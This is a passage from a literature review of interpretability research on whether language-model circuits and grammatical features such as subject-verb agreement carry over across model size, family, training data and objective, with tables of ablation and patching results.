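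That paper still supports the idea that the same mechanism reappears across model sizes. It compared copying circuits for inputs from different frequency bands and found that they shared a core of heads. Heads with the induction pattern were concentrated in this core in every tested model with more than 70 million parameters, and all 25 such heads in Pythia 1.4B belonged to it. Circuits can therefore share the heads that do the copying but differ in their other heads, so their total sizes may be weak evidence of whether the central mechanism is the same.

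### Three models of the same size

Tigges and colleagues note that they studied simple tasks in a single model family, Pythia, so the similarities might be specific to that family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the indirect object task in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE was trained on text similar to OLMo's, but it replaces each MLP with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and uses only 8 of them for each token.

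Xu selected heads by what they attend to, then replaced their outputs with average values. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points. A prediction counts as correct only if the right name is the model's most probable next token.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Without previous-token heads | Without name-movers | Without S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
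| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

Removing previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before the current one, ruins performance in Pythia but not in OLMoE or OLMo. The most important kind of head is different in each model, and Xu found similar differences on three other tasks. On one of these, which involves comparing years, removing the heads selected for the task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

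This is serious evidence against circuits carrying over between model families, but the models are probably more alike than the table suggests. In OLMoE, removing S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 (in logits, the scores a model turns into probabilities). S-inhibition heads matter in all three models when judged by this advantage, which is the measure Tigges and colleagues used.

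Accuracy is a poor measure of how well OLMoE tells the two names apart. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 percent of prompts, but it often ranks some other word above both. Its accuracy rises by 26 points without previous-token heads, but this could be because it predicts fewer of these other words rather than because it distinguishes the names better.

Pythia may also rely on name-movers more than it appears to. Removing random heads from the same layers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the 7-point gain from removing name-movers isn't remarkable. When Xu removed the name-movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6 percent and the model began to favor the wrong name. Other heads may compensate when only the name-movers are missing. Xu also chose name-movers by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues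 required them to copy names and to affect the result.

The effect of removing previous-token heads is harder to explain. These heads normally supply induction heads with information, but removing the induction heads lowered Pythia's score by only 1 point. Pythia must depend on its previous-token heads in some other way, or removing them damages the model more generally. Either way, someone who studied only Pythia 1B would be misled about which heads matter most in OLMo, a model of the same size.

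### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In a student workshop paper, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models that varied in both size and family. They asked the models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations between versions of each question that had the two numbers in opposite orders. All six models answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly, so internal differences between them can't be due to some models failing the task.

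In four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, one or two attention heads seemed to write the answer into the last position. The heads' outputs and the vectors leaving their layer separated "yes" questions from "no" questions, but the vectors entering the layer didn't. Moving a head's output along the direction that separated the two kinds of question shifted the model's answer.

In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the separation appeared in layers before the highest-scoring head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models compute the answer earlier and spread the computation over more heads. The next table gives the two highest patching scores in each model. A score of 1 would mean that copying a single head's output completely reversed the preference. Depth is the top head's layer number, counting from 0, divided by the number of layers.

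| Model | Depth of top head | Top score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The Qwen models are consistent. Their top heads are at similar relative depths, as the agreement heads were in Gemma, even though the models come from two generations and have 28 or 36 layers. Gemma's low scores also fit the conclusion that its computation is more distributed. Llama's scores don't fit the same conclusion, because its top head stands out from the second more clearly than the top head does in any of the Qwen models. The case for a different mechanism in Llama therefore depends on when the separation appears.

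Bhardia and colleagues found that point by plotting each layer's vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. Information that lies in another direction wouldn't show up in the plot, though a probe might find it. This could affect Qwen more than Llama, because Qwen2.5 compresses its middle layers heavily. Some of the difference in timing may therefore come from the plots. Training a probe on each layer would be an easy check.

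The evidence that the heads connect in the same way is also weaker than the evidence that similar heads exist. The strongest measured connection between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3 1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5 3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.02 in Qwen3 4B.

The two models that differ from Qwen are also the two largest, and both are fine-tuned to follow instructions. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the largest Qwen model is nearly as big as Llama and still shows the Qwen pattern. But the study can't separate the effects of model family and fine-tuning. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) also argues that a model's design can matter more than its size for how localised its circuits are.

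### Chinchilla and the letters A to D

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) began circuit analysis of much larger models with *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* They studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. The model's task was to give the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

One of their methods takes advantage of the way a transformer adds up its components' outputs. Leaving out the input embedding, its final scores for the possible next tokens are

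$$\text{scores} = \frac{1}{r}\, W_U \sum_{\text{heads, MLPs}} \text{output}$$

where $W_U$ converts vectors into token scores and $r$ is a scaling factor. Because this is a sum, one run of the model gives the direct contribution of every head and MLP, however many there are. Forty-five of them (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the total positive contribution to the right letter. Patching in all 45 recovered most of the model's performance.

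Some of these heads attended from the last position to the correct letter and copied it. Lieberum and colleagues called them "correct letter" heads and studied how they recognise the letter. The researchers reduced the vectors that determine where these heads attend to three dimensions without hurting performance. The remaining information seemed to represent an item's position in the list, such as "second".

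The heads use something like position in a list, but also something specific to the usual letters A, B, C and D. When the researchers replaced these with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did poorly at the task.

The Chinchilla study shows that patching and similar methods can identify important components in a model 25 times as large as the largest one in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits. It doesn't show that a small model's circuit reappears in a larger one, because it had no small-model circuit for comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 26 percent when it had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 percent. The smaller model presumably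 had no working circuit for the task.

Small models already get agreement right in most sentences, so researchers could look for the same circuit in both the smallest and the largest models.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model in commercial use at the time. They trained a second network with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's MLPs. This let them graph which features influenced which others in producing the answer to a given prompt, and test the graph by changing those features in Haiku itself.

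In one case study, researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for "small" and "opposite" led to features for "large", and other features determined the language of the answer. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual in this circuit, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku produced a synonym in each language.

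They also compared Haiku with a smaller model. For each paragraph and its translation, they recorded the features active anywhere in each text, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the overlap:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two texts each activate 60 features and share 40 of them, the overlap is 40 out of 80 distinct features, or 50 percent. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers and higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. In a summary of the work, Anthropic says that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, and concludes that shared circuitry increases with scale.

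Two models of undisclosed size are too few to establish a trend, and shared features don't necessarily form the same circuit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that overlap rises with text length, apparently because the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. This makes the percentages hard to compare with those from other studies, though it doesn't invalidate a comparison on the same paragraphs.

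The finding is also mostly about meaning rather than grammar. A paragraph and its translation have the same content but often different grammar, so a high overlap could come entirely from features for topics and concepts. For verb agreement, the overlap between languages grew with size in only some model families.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement network can produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. The interventions on Haiku make this less of a concern in the published cases. It is more of a concern when someone looks for a small model's circuit in a large model's graph and doesn't find it, because the large model may have the circuit even if its replacement doesn't.

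These graphs are also limited for studying agreement, because the replacement network covers only the MLPs and the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given. In the cabinet sentence, a graph could show that plural information arrives from "keys" and raises the probability of "are", but not why a head attended to "keys" rather than "cabinet". The account of Pythia-70M lacks the same explanation.

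### Mechanisms that small models may lack

A circuit can reappear in a larger model but explain less of the behavior there, because the larger model has learned another way to do the same thing. Planning may be one such way. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for the rhyme word, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began. Changing the planned word changed the structure of the line that led up to it.

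*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looked for similar features in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Planning improved with size, but even the largest model rarely planned several tokens ahead. If larger models plan more, some grammatical choices could depend on words the model hasn't yet produced. For example, a model might produce "an" because it has already selected "apple". A circuit from a model that doesn't plan would not include this dependence.

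*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes open circuit research on models above 8 billion parameters as rare, and feature-based work as rarer still because few of the necessary replacement networks are public. Barez and colleagues report that training one for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider the approach intractable for frontier models. Many recent models, including OLMoE, also use a mixture-of-experts design. Patching an activation in such a model can change which experts process it in later layers, making it hard to tell whether the patched information or the change of experts altered the output.

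Little of the work on large models concerns grammar. The studies of Chinchilla and Haiku dealt with answer letters, opposites, state capitals, addition and rhyme. Researchers have traced the mechanism for filler-gap dependencies in larger models than any other grammatical mechanism, but only up to 12 billion parameters. They could use the patching methods from the Chinchilla study to test subject-verb agreement directly at 70 billion parameters, starting with a search for a counterpart of Gemma's late agreement head.

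## How do the amount and mixture of training text change what is encoded?

The Pythia models all learned from the same text, which makes them useful for studying the effect of size. To study the effect of the text, researchers need to keep the model fixed and vary the amount of text, its languages or its kind, such as web pages, code or speech to children.

The effect of the amount of training text is the best understood. Models learn basic agreement within the first few billion tokens, but the components responsible for it keep changing long afterwards. The languages in the training text affect which grammatical components a model has, although different languages share many of these components. Researchers have also run careful experiments on the kind of text, but most measure only behaviour.

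### Agreement within 2 percent of training

Checkpoints show what a model encodes as it trains on more text, while its size and the source of the text stay the same. Li and Subramani ran their probes on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The probes predicted inflection accurately even at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly after that. Word identity was easiest to recover early on and tended to get harder as training continued.

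High accuracy at the first checkpoint doesn't prove that the model had already learned inflection. Even a model with random parameters gives "key" and "keys" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors belong to plural words. Selectivity, which partly corrects for this, rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then levelled off. But selectivity also rises when word identity becomes harder to decode, so it is uncertain exactly when the model learned inflection.

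Pythia models learn subject-verb agreement early in training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds. A model got a pair right only if it preferred "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, every model got less than 2 percent of pairs right, because the models favoured the singular verb even after plural subjects. After 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, the median score of the smaller models was 96.9 percent, and Pythia 1B scored 99.0 percent. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 91.7 and 94.8 percent.

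The early preference for singular verbs fits the idea that singular is the default. A simpler explanation is that singular verbs such as "is" are more common.

### The circuit keeps changing

Yao and colleagues also looked at which neurons and attention heads produce this behaviour. Let $G$ be the average log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. They test a set of components by replacing its activations, either with their average values ($G_{\text{avg}}$) or with the values from the other phrase in the pair ($G_{\text{swap}}$):

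$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}$$

Here $G'$ is the same log ratio when the whole phrase changes. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, $G$ is 3.48 and $G'$ is −3.48. Setting the identified circuit to its average values lowers $G$ to 0.76, which gives a necessity of 78 percent. Swapping in the values from the changed phrase lowers it to −2.29, which gives a sufficiency of 83 percent.

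At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject noun and counted how many it took to reach 50 percent on both measures. The count generally fell after the models had learned agreement, then levelled off about halfway through training. But the decline wasn't steady. For Pythia 1B, the count was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These counts are estimates, since the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. In two of the smaller models, the count rose sharply when the training error spiked.

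The number of important neurons fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but all 21 were among the original 42, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training. The attention heads changed more. Two heads in layer 15 of Pythia 1B carried the subject's number at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the neurons stayed in use and switched to the new head. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues' finding, at the level of whole heads and MLPs, that the steps of a circuit stayed the same while its components changed.

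The final circuit in Pythia 1B has one head and 18 neurons. Ten of these neurons are at the subject noun. They respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns. This strengthens the case that plural is the marked value, because neurons are part of the model itself, while the earlier evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which might favour plural features for reasons unrelated to the model. The circuit doesn't cover the whole mechanism. The researchers picked some of its neurons by hand, and another head also carries part of the signal.

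### From "-ists" to plural nouns

It is hard to follow a feature through training with ordinary sparse autoencoders, because each checkpoint would get its own dictionary. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several checkpoints together:

$$h_c \approx b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i^{c}$$

Each feature has a single strength $\alpha_i$, calculated from the activations of all the checkpoints, but a separate direction $\phi_i^c$ for each checkpoint $c$. The researchers then estimated how much switching off the feature would change the model's preference for the right verb at each checkpoint. Calling this effect $E_c$, the checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect is

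$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_k |E_k|}$$

The table shows the shares of some features from the middle layer of Pythia 1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

| The feature responds to | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
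| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the features that matter for agreement respond to particular pieces of words, while later ones respond to broader classes. The model's accuracy rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so the change in features from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens happened while its behaviour was nearly constant. In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

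The shares are relative, so a share of 0.99 doesn't mean that a feature has a large effect. The researchers labelled the features by hand and looked only at the middle layer. Even so, the results fit well with those of Yao and colleagues, as both studies found that agreement was in place by about 4 billion tokens and that its internal basis changed afterwards. An interpretability finding from a lightly trained model may therefore not hold in a fully trained one of the same size, even if both produce the correct verb form.

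### More training is not a larger model

A small model with more training can't substitute for a larger one, although more training and larger size both tend to improve text prediction. Pythia 1B, for example, has 128 attention heads at every checkpoint. More training can change how the model uses them, but it can't add heads or layers or lengthen the model's vectors. Researchers therefore can't learn from its checkpoints whether a model with 1,000 heads would spread the same task over more of them.

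More training could, however, explain some of the simplification Solinsky and Pakhomov saw between Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma and Llama models. According to the figures Li and Subramani list, Gemma was trained on about 7 times as much text as Pythia, and Llama on 50 times as much. In Pythia 1B, the number of neurons needed for agreement fell with training alone, although features in embeddings may not change in the same way as neurons in a circuit.

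"More training" is also ambiguous, because a later checkpoint has taken more steps and has usually seen more distinct text. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) separates the two for a pattern in masked models, in which some heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its subject. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had found that this pattern appears abruptly at a consistent point in training, and that the models' grammatical abilities depend on it. *Attention Head Specialization* trained small BERT models on 5,000, 20,000 or 60,000 sequences of text, for 15,000 steps each. The pattern emerged abruptly only with enough text, so repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding data. The most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size.

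*How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measures how consistently a model's activations respond to grammatical differences in minimal pairs. It tracks this measure through training and compares it across random seeds, Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two corpora. The paper describes a "critical period" in which this sensitivity develops quickly and models with different seeds become more alike, but its own statistic shows more divergence between seeds later in training.

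A more basic problem with their comparison is that one corpus is 7 GB of mixed text and the other is 13 GB of Wikipedia, so a difference between the resulting models could come from either the amount of text or its source.

### One circuit for English and Chinese

Monolingual models trained on different languages offer a stronger test of the effect of training text, because they may have almost no words in common. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese on the indirect object task.

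In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads had the same functions in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in the English and Chinese versions of the task was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. The researchers also compared GPT-2 Small with a Chinese model that had the same architecture and number of parameters, and found that both had learned much the same sequence of steps. One difference was that the Chinese model had a copy-suppression head that suppressed the repeated name, as in Pythia but not GPT-2.

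This is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on the training language. But copying names works the same way in English and Chinese, so the task provides little evidence about grammar that differs between them.

The team's second task does involve such a difference. In English, a model has to continue "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked", while in Chinese the verb keeps the same form. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, a group of late heads copied the verb in both languages. Removing them lowered the correct verb in the model's ranking by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Another head, which promotes past-tense words, was often active in English but not in Chinese.

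The last few MLPs mattered almost only in English. Without them, the share of English prompts on which the right verb was the model's top choice fell from 58 to 18 percent. In Chinese, it barely changed, from 25.1 to 24.2 percent. The low starting point in Chinese weakens the comparison, since the model already failed on most prompts, but a proportionally similar drop would still have been visible.

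Qwen therefore seems to use shared components to find the verb and language-specific ones to inflect it. This suggests that a finding about past-tense MLPs in an English model may not apply to a Chinese model, whatever their sizes, but a finding about copying probably will.

### Does the balance of languages matter?

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied larger models trained on very different mixtures of languages. Over 90 percent of Llama-3-8B's training text is English, while Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. The researchers trained probes on each model's middle layer to recognise concepts such as number, gender and tense in each language. They then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most affected each probe.

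For some concepts, the overlap between languages reached 50 percent, meaning that two languages shared about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 61 percent, which is close to chance. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of these features, accuracy fell to 64 percent.

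They also changed single features while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. These changes in the model's output are more convincing evidence than the probes alone, although some required activations far outside the normal range and some produced nonsense.

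The overlap was similar in Llama and Aya. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need balanced training text to develop shared grammatical concepts, as long as it has enough. That may be right, but there are two reasons for caution.

Even a small share of a huge corpus is a lot of text. If only 5 percent of Llama's 15 trillion training tokens were in languages other than English, that would be 750 billion tokens, more than twice Pythia's entire training text. The result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on 300 billion tokens in the same proportions would share as much across languages.

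Both autoencoders also learned their features from a mostly English corpus. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct activations from other languages, but the autoencoders were still unlikely to learn a separate feature that is useful only in Turkish. This would make both models look more multilingual than they are.

The crosscoder results suggest that languages share more features as training continues. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in six languages, using checkpoints of BLOOM 1B after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion, although the model performed about equally well at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared less. Most of the features Hindi shared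 with the other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

Bayazit and colleagues suggest that this is because Hindi and Arabic have more complex agreement. In Hindi, for example, a verb can agree with its object. They also mention that some kinds of agreement may be rare in the training text. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the second predicts that more Hindi text would help.

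Their account of language-specific features merging into shared ones is harder to assess. A crosscoder calculates each feature's strength from all the checkpoints together, so the languages that activate a feature don't show which languages it responded to at the 6-billion-token checkpoint alone.

### Code, web text and speech to children

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen trained models with 374 million parameters on different proportions of web text and code, using five random seeds for each mixture. If the total amount of text is fixed, adding code means removing English, so worse grammar could be due to either. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore used two designs. In one, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while code rose from 0 to 90 percent, which left only 13 billion tokens of English at the upper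 end. In the other, English stayed at 132 billion tokens and code came on top:

$$N_{\text{total}} = \frac{N_{\text{English}}}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the share of code. At 50 percent code, the total is 264 billion tokens. The researchers also trained English-only models on the larger totals, so that they could separate the effect of code from that of more training.

More code in the training data improved results on tasks with structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but could make them worse on tasks about syntax or word forms. These tasks came from a general question-answering benchmark, so a lower score could reflect poorer question answering, poorer grammar or both. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether training on a lot of code changes which attention heads a model uses to find subjects, or whether the model uses those same heads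 to match brackets.

Speech to children is simpler than most web text, but small models seem to learn a lot of grammar from it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes masked language models with 8 million parameters that were trained on 30 million words of it. They scored about as well on syntax as standard models with more than ten times as many parameters and a thousand times as much training text.

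This result may reflect the tests as much as the training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that BLiMP covers core constructions that probably occur in any corpus, including speech to children. Such tests may not distinguish well between corpora, and tests of rarer constructions would be more informative. The result also concerns only behaviour, so the small models could still differ internally from the large ones.

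### Removing a construction

Researchers can also remove a single construction from the training text and test whether the model still handles it. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) deleted only 0.22 percent of the sentences in a 100-million-word corpus to remove direct evidence for one rule of question formation.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied this method to many of the constructions in BLiMP. The models lost little accuracy, even though they were small and trained on little text. The work concludes that models can learn a construction from indirect evidence, such as related constructions still in the corpus. If so, the exact contents of the training text may matter less for grammar than expected.

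Later work suggests that some of this evidence is direct. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affected a model's prediction. Some of the influential sentences contain a related construction, such as one in which "personalities" is the subject of "portray themselves", which may help with harder cases of the same agreement. But others are direct examples that the filter missed. The phrase "those products" shows that "those" takes a plural noun, but it stayed in the corpus because "products" wasn't on the filter's list of nouns.

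*Under the Influence* (2026) raises the same concern and describes an experiment that avoids the problem by inserting made-up words into the training text. Models learned the grammar of these words from direct examples but failed to infer it from indirect ones. The paper also filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the 83 million words in an earlier filtering study. This larger scale should make it easier to see whether the results depend on the amount of text.

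It would be valuable to repeat the filtering experiment and examine the model's internal mechanisms. Suppose a model never reads a sentence in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb, but still prefers "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". If it used the same kind of late attention head as a model trained on unfiltered text, the head would be a fairly general solution that doesn't depend on seeing such sentences. If it used a different mechanism, filtering the training text would have changed how the model produces this behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

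### Mixture and size together

Testing whether the effect of training text depends on model size requires training models of several sizes on each of several mixtures. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using models of 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used four mixtures containing 0 to 12 percent code, and kept the general architecture, vocabulary and amount of text the same.

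The researchers mainly asked whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, helps a model learn language. Earlier work had suggested that it helps by preparing the model for grammar. The warm-up improved average scores on general benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture. But these gains didn't consistently come with better BLiMP scores, so the researchers doubt the grammatical explanation. They ran most combinations only once and measured grammar only through the models' behaviour.

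None of these studies varies both mixture and size in this way while also measuring how the models encode grammar. The models needed to do so already exist in DataDecide, a public suite from the Allen Institute for AI that covers 25 training corpora and many model sizes up to 1 billion parameters. Researchers could count the neurons needed for agreement in each model, as Yao and colleagues did in Pythia, and check whether the difference in that count between small and large models is the same for every corpus.

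## How do the training objective and later fine-tuning change what is encoded?

Two models of the same size trained on the same text can still differ in what they learned to predict and in any later training. These differences matter because most research on grammar inside language models uses BERT and its variants, which are masked models, while chatbots are mostly causal models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions.

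The training objective clearly affects where in a sentence a model needs grammatical information. There is weaker evidence that it affects how much grammar a model learns, because the best-known difference depends partly on how researchers score the models. Fine-tuning seems to leave number and tense about as easy to decode as before, but researchers know less about how it affects the circuits that use them.

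### Choosing an article before the noun

If researchers hide the article in *Der Hund schläft* ("The dog is sleeping"), a masked model can use the gender of *Hund* to predict *der*. A causal model predicts *der* before it reaches *Hund*, so it can only estimate what kind of noun is coming. Similarly, in "She ate an apple", a masked model can use "apple" to predict "an", while a causal model produces "an" first and then needs a word that starts with a vowel sound.

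A causal model can still know that *Hund* is masculine, but this knowledge affects its prediction of the noun. Suppose it gives *der* and *die* a probability of 0.3 each at the start of the sentence, and then gives *Hund* a probability of 0.001 after *der* and 0.00001 after *die*. If these are the only two candidates and we ignore the rest of the sentence, the model's implied probability that the article before *Hund* is *der* is

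$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.001}{0.3 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.99$$

Comparing whole sentences would therefore show that the model gets the gender right. But a researcher could find the gender of *Hund* in the vector at the article only in the masked model, so the German study needed a custom classifier for its two causal models.

The objective matters less for the cabinet sentence, because "keys" comes before "are" and both kinds of model can use it. The mechanisms can still differ, because information in a causal model moves only from earlier words to later ones, while in BERT the verb can also affect the vector at "keys". BERT could have attention heads that carry grammatical number from the verb back to the subject, which is impossible in a causal model of any size.

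### Nine points on BLiMP

Graichen and colleagues ran a regression on 134 average BLiMP scores and found that causal models score 8.9 percentage points lower than masked models trained on the same amount of text. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the plausible range is roughly 5 to 13 points. They suggest that masked models form better representations of sentences because they learn from the words on both sides of each masked word.

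Another possible reason is the scoring, since a causal model predicts each token from the earlier ones and a masked model from all the others. In "The keys on the cabinet is old", a causal model can penalise the agreement error when it predicts "is". A masked model can penalise the same error twice, when it predicts "is" and when it predicts "keys", so it might score higher without encoding more grammar.

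In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained models with 119 million parameters on 100 million words, varying the share of masked and next-word prediction. Every model with some masked training did better on BLiMP when it could use the words on both sides than when it could use only the earlier ones. Each comparison uses the same parameters, so the difference comes from how the model processes the sentence during the test.

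With two-sided scoring, replacing 6.25 percent of the causal training with masked training raised the BLiMP score by 4.2 points. The masked training may have mainly taught the model to use the words that follow, which purely causal training never requires, rather than improved its grammar.

The confidence of the predictions also affects the scores. Charpentier and Samuel adjusted each model's temperature, a single number that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme. This raised masked scores by about 2 points on average and barely changed causal ones. Scoring choices may therefore account for a good part of the nine points, though it isn't clear how much.

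The deficit also doesn't appear in the review's other data. In a second regression, on 1,577 accuracy scores from tests other than benchmarks, causal models scored 1.8 points higher than masked ones, but the difference is not statistically significant (the plausible range is from about 4 points lower to 8 points higher). The comparison is rough because the tests cover many languages and kinds of grammar, but it gives no sign of a general nine-point disadvantage.

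### The training recipe can matter more

Charpentier and Samuel wrote their paper for BabyLM, a contest to train good language models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers' masked baseline scored 69.2 percent on BLiMP, and their causal baseline scored 73.1. LTG-BERT, the masked design behind the first baseline, had reached 85.3 percent under the same word limit. It was tested on a slightly different set, but the 16-point gap between the two masked models is much larger than the gap of about 4 points between the baselines. LTG-BERT probably scored higher mainly because the baselines had a smaller training budget.

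In earlier rounds of the BabyLM contest, masked training had seemed better than causal training. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the 2023 round, the masked model RoBERTa beat the causal model Llama 2 on BLiMP, even though Llama 2 is far larger and was trained on much more text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concluded that combining the two objectives works better than using either alone.

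That conclusion did not hold in a Chinese version of the contest. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top-ranked team got worse results when it added causal training. The team's explanation is that all the tests used two-sided scoring, so causal training reduced training on the masked objective without improving anything the tests measured.

We can't tell from existing studies which objective is better for grammar in large models. Only 13 percent of the studies in the review by Graichen and colleagues compare masked and causal models, while 59 percent use only masked models and 28 percent use only causal ones. The review's BLiMP results for the largest models all come from causal models, so moving from BERT to a large chatbot changes both the objective and the size, and either could explain a difference between the two models.

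### Pairs trained on the same text

To separate the effects of objective and size, researchers need masked and causal models of several sizes that are otherwise the same. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built such a suite, Ettin, in *Seq vs Seq*. It pairs a masked model with a causal model at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The models in each pair differ only in their objective and in whether they can attend to later words.

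Even these models don't learn from the same number of predictions when trained on the same text. A causal model predicts nearly every token, while the masked models predicted only 30 percent of tokens for most of their training. Over 2 trillion tokens, that is roughly 0.6 trillion predictions for a masked model. This difference follows from the objective, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but a masked model might do worse simply because it has learned from fewer predictions.

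Weller and colleagues tested the models mainly on practical tasks and did not probe them for grammar. Masked models did better at classification and search, and causal models at generating text. The masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 percent at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, slightly above the 88.2 percent of a causal model with 400 million.

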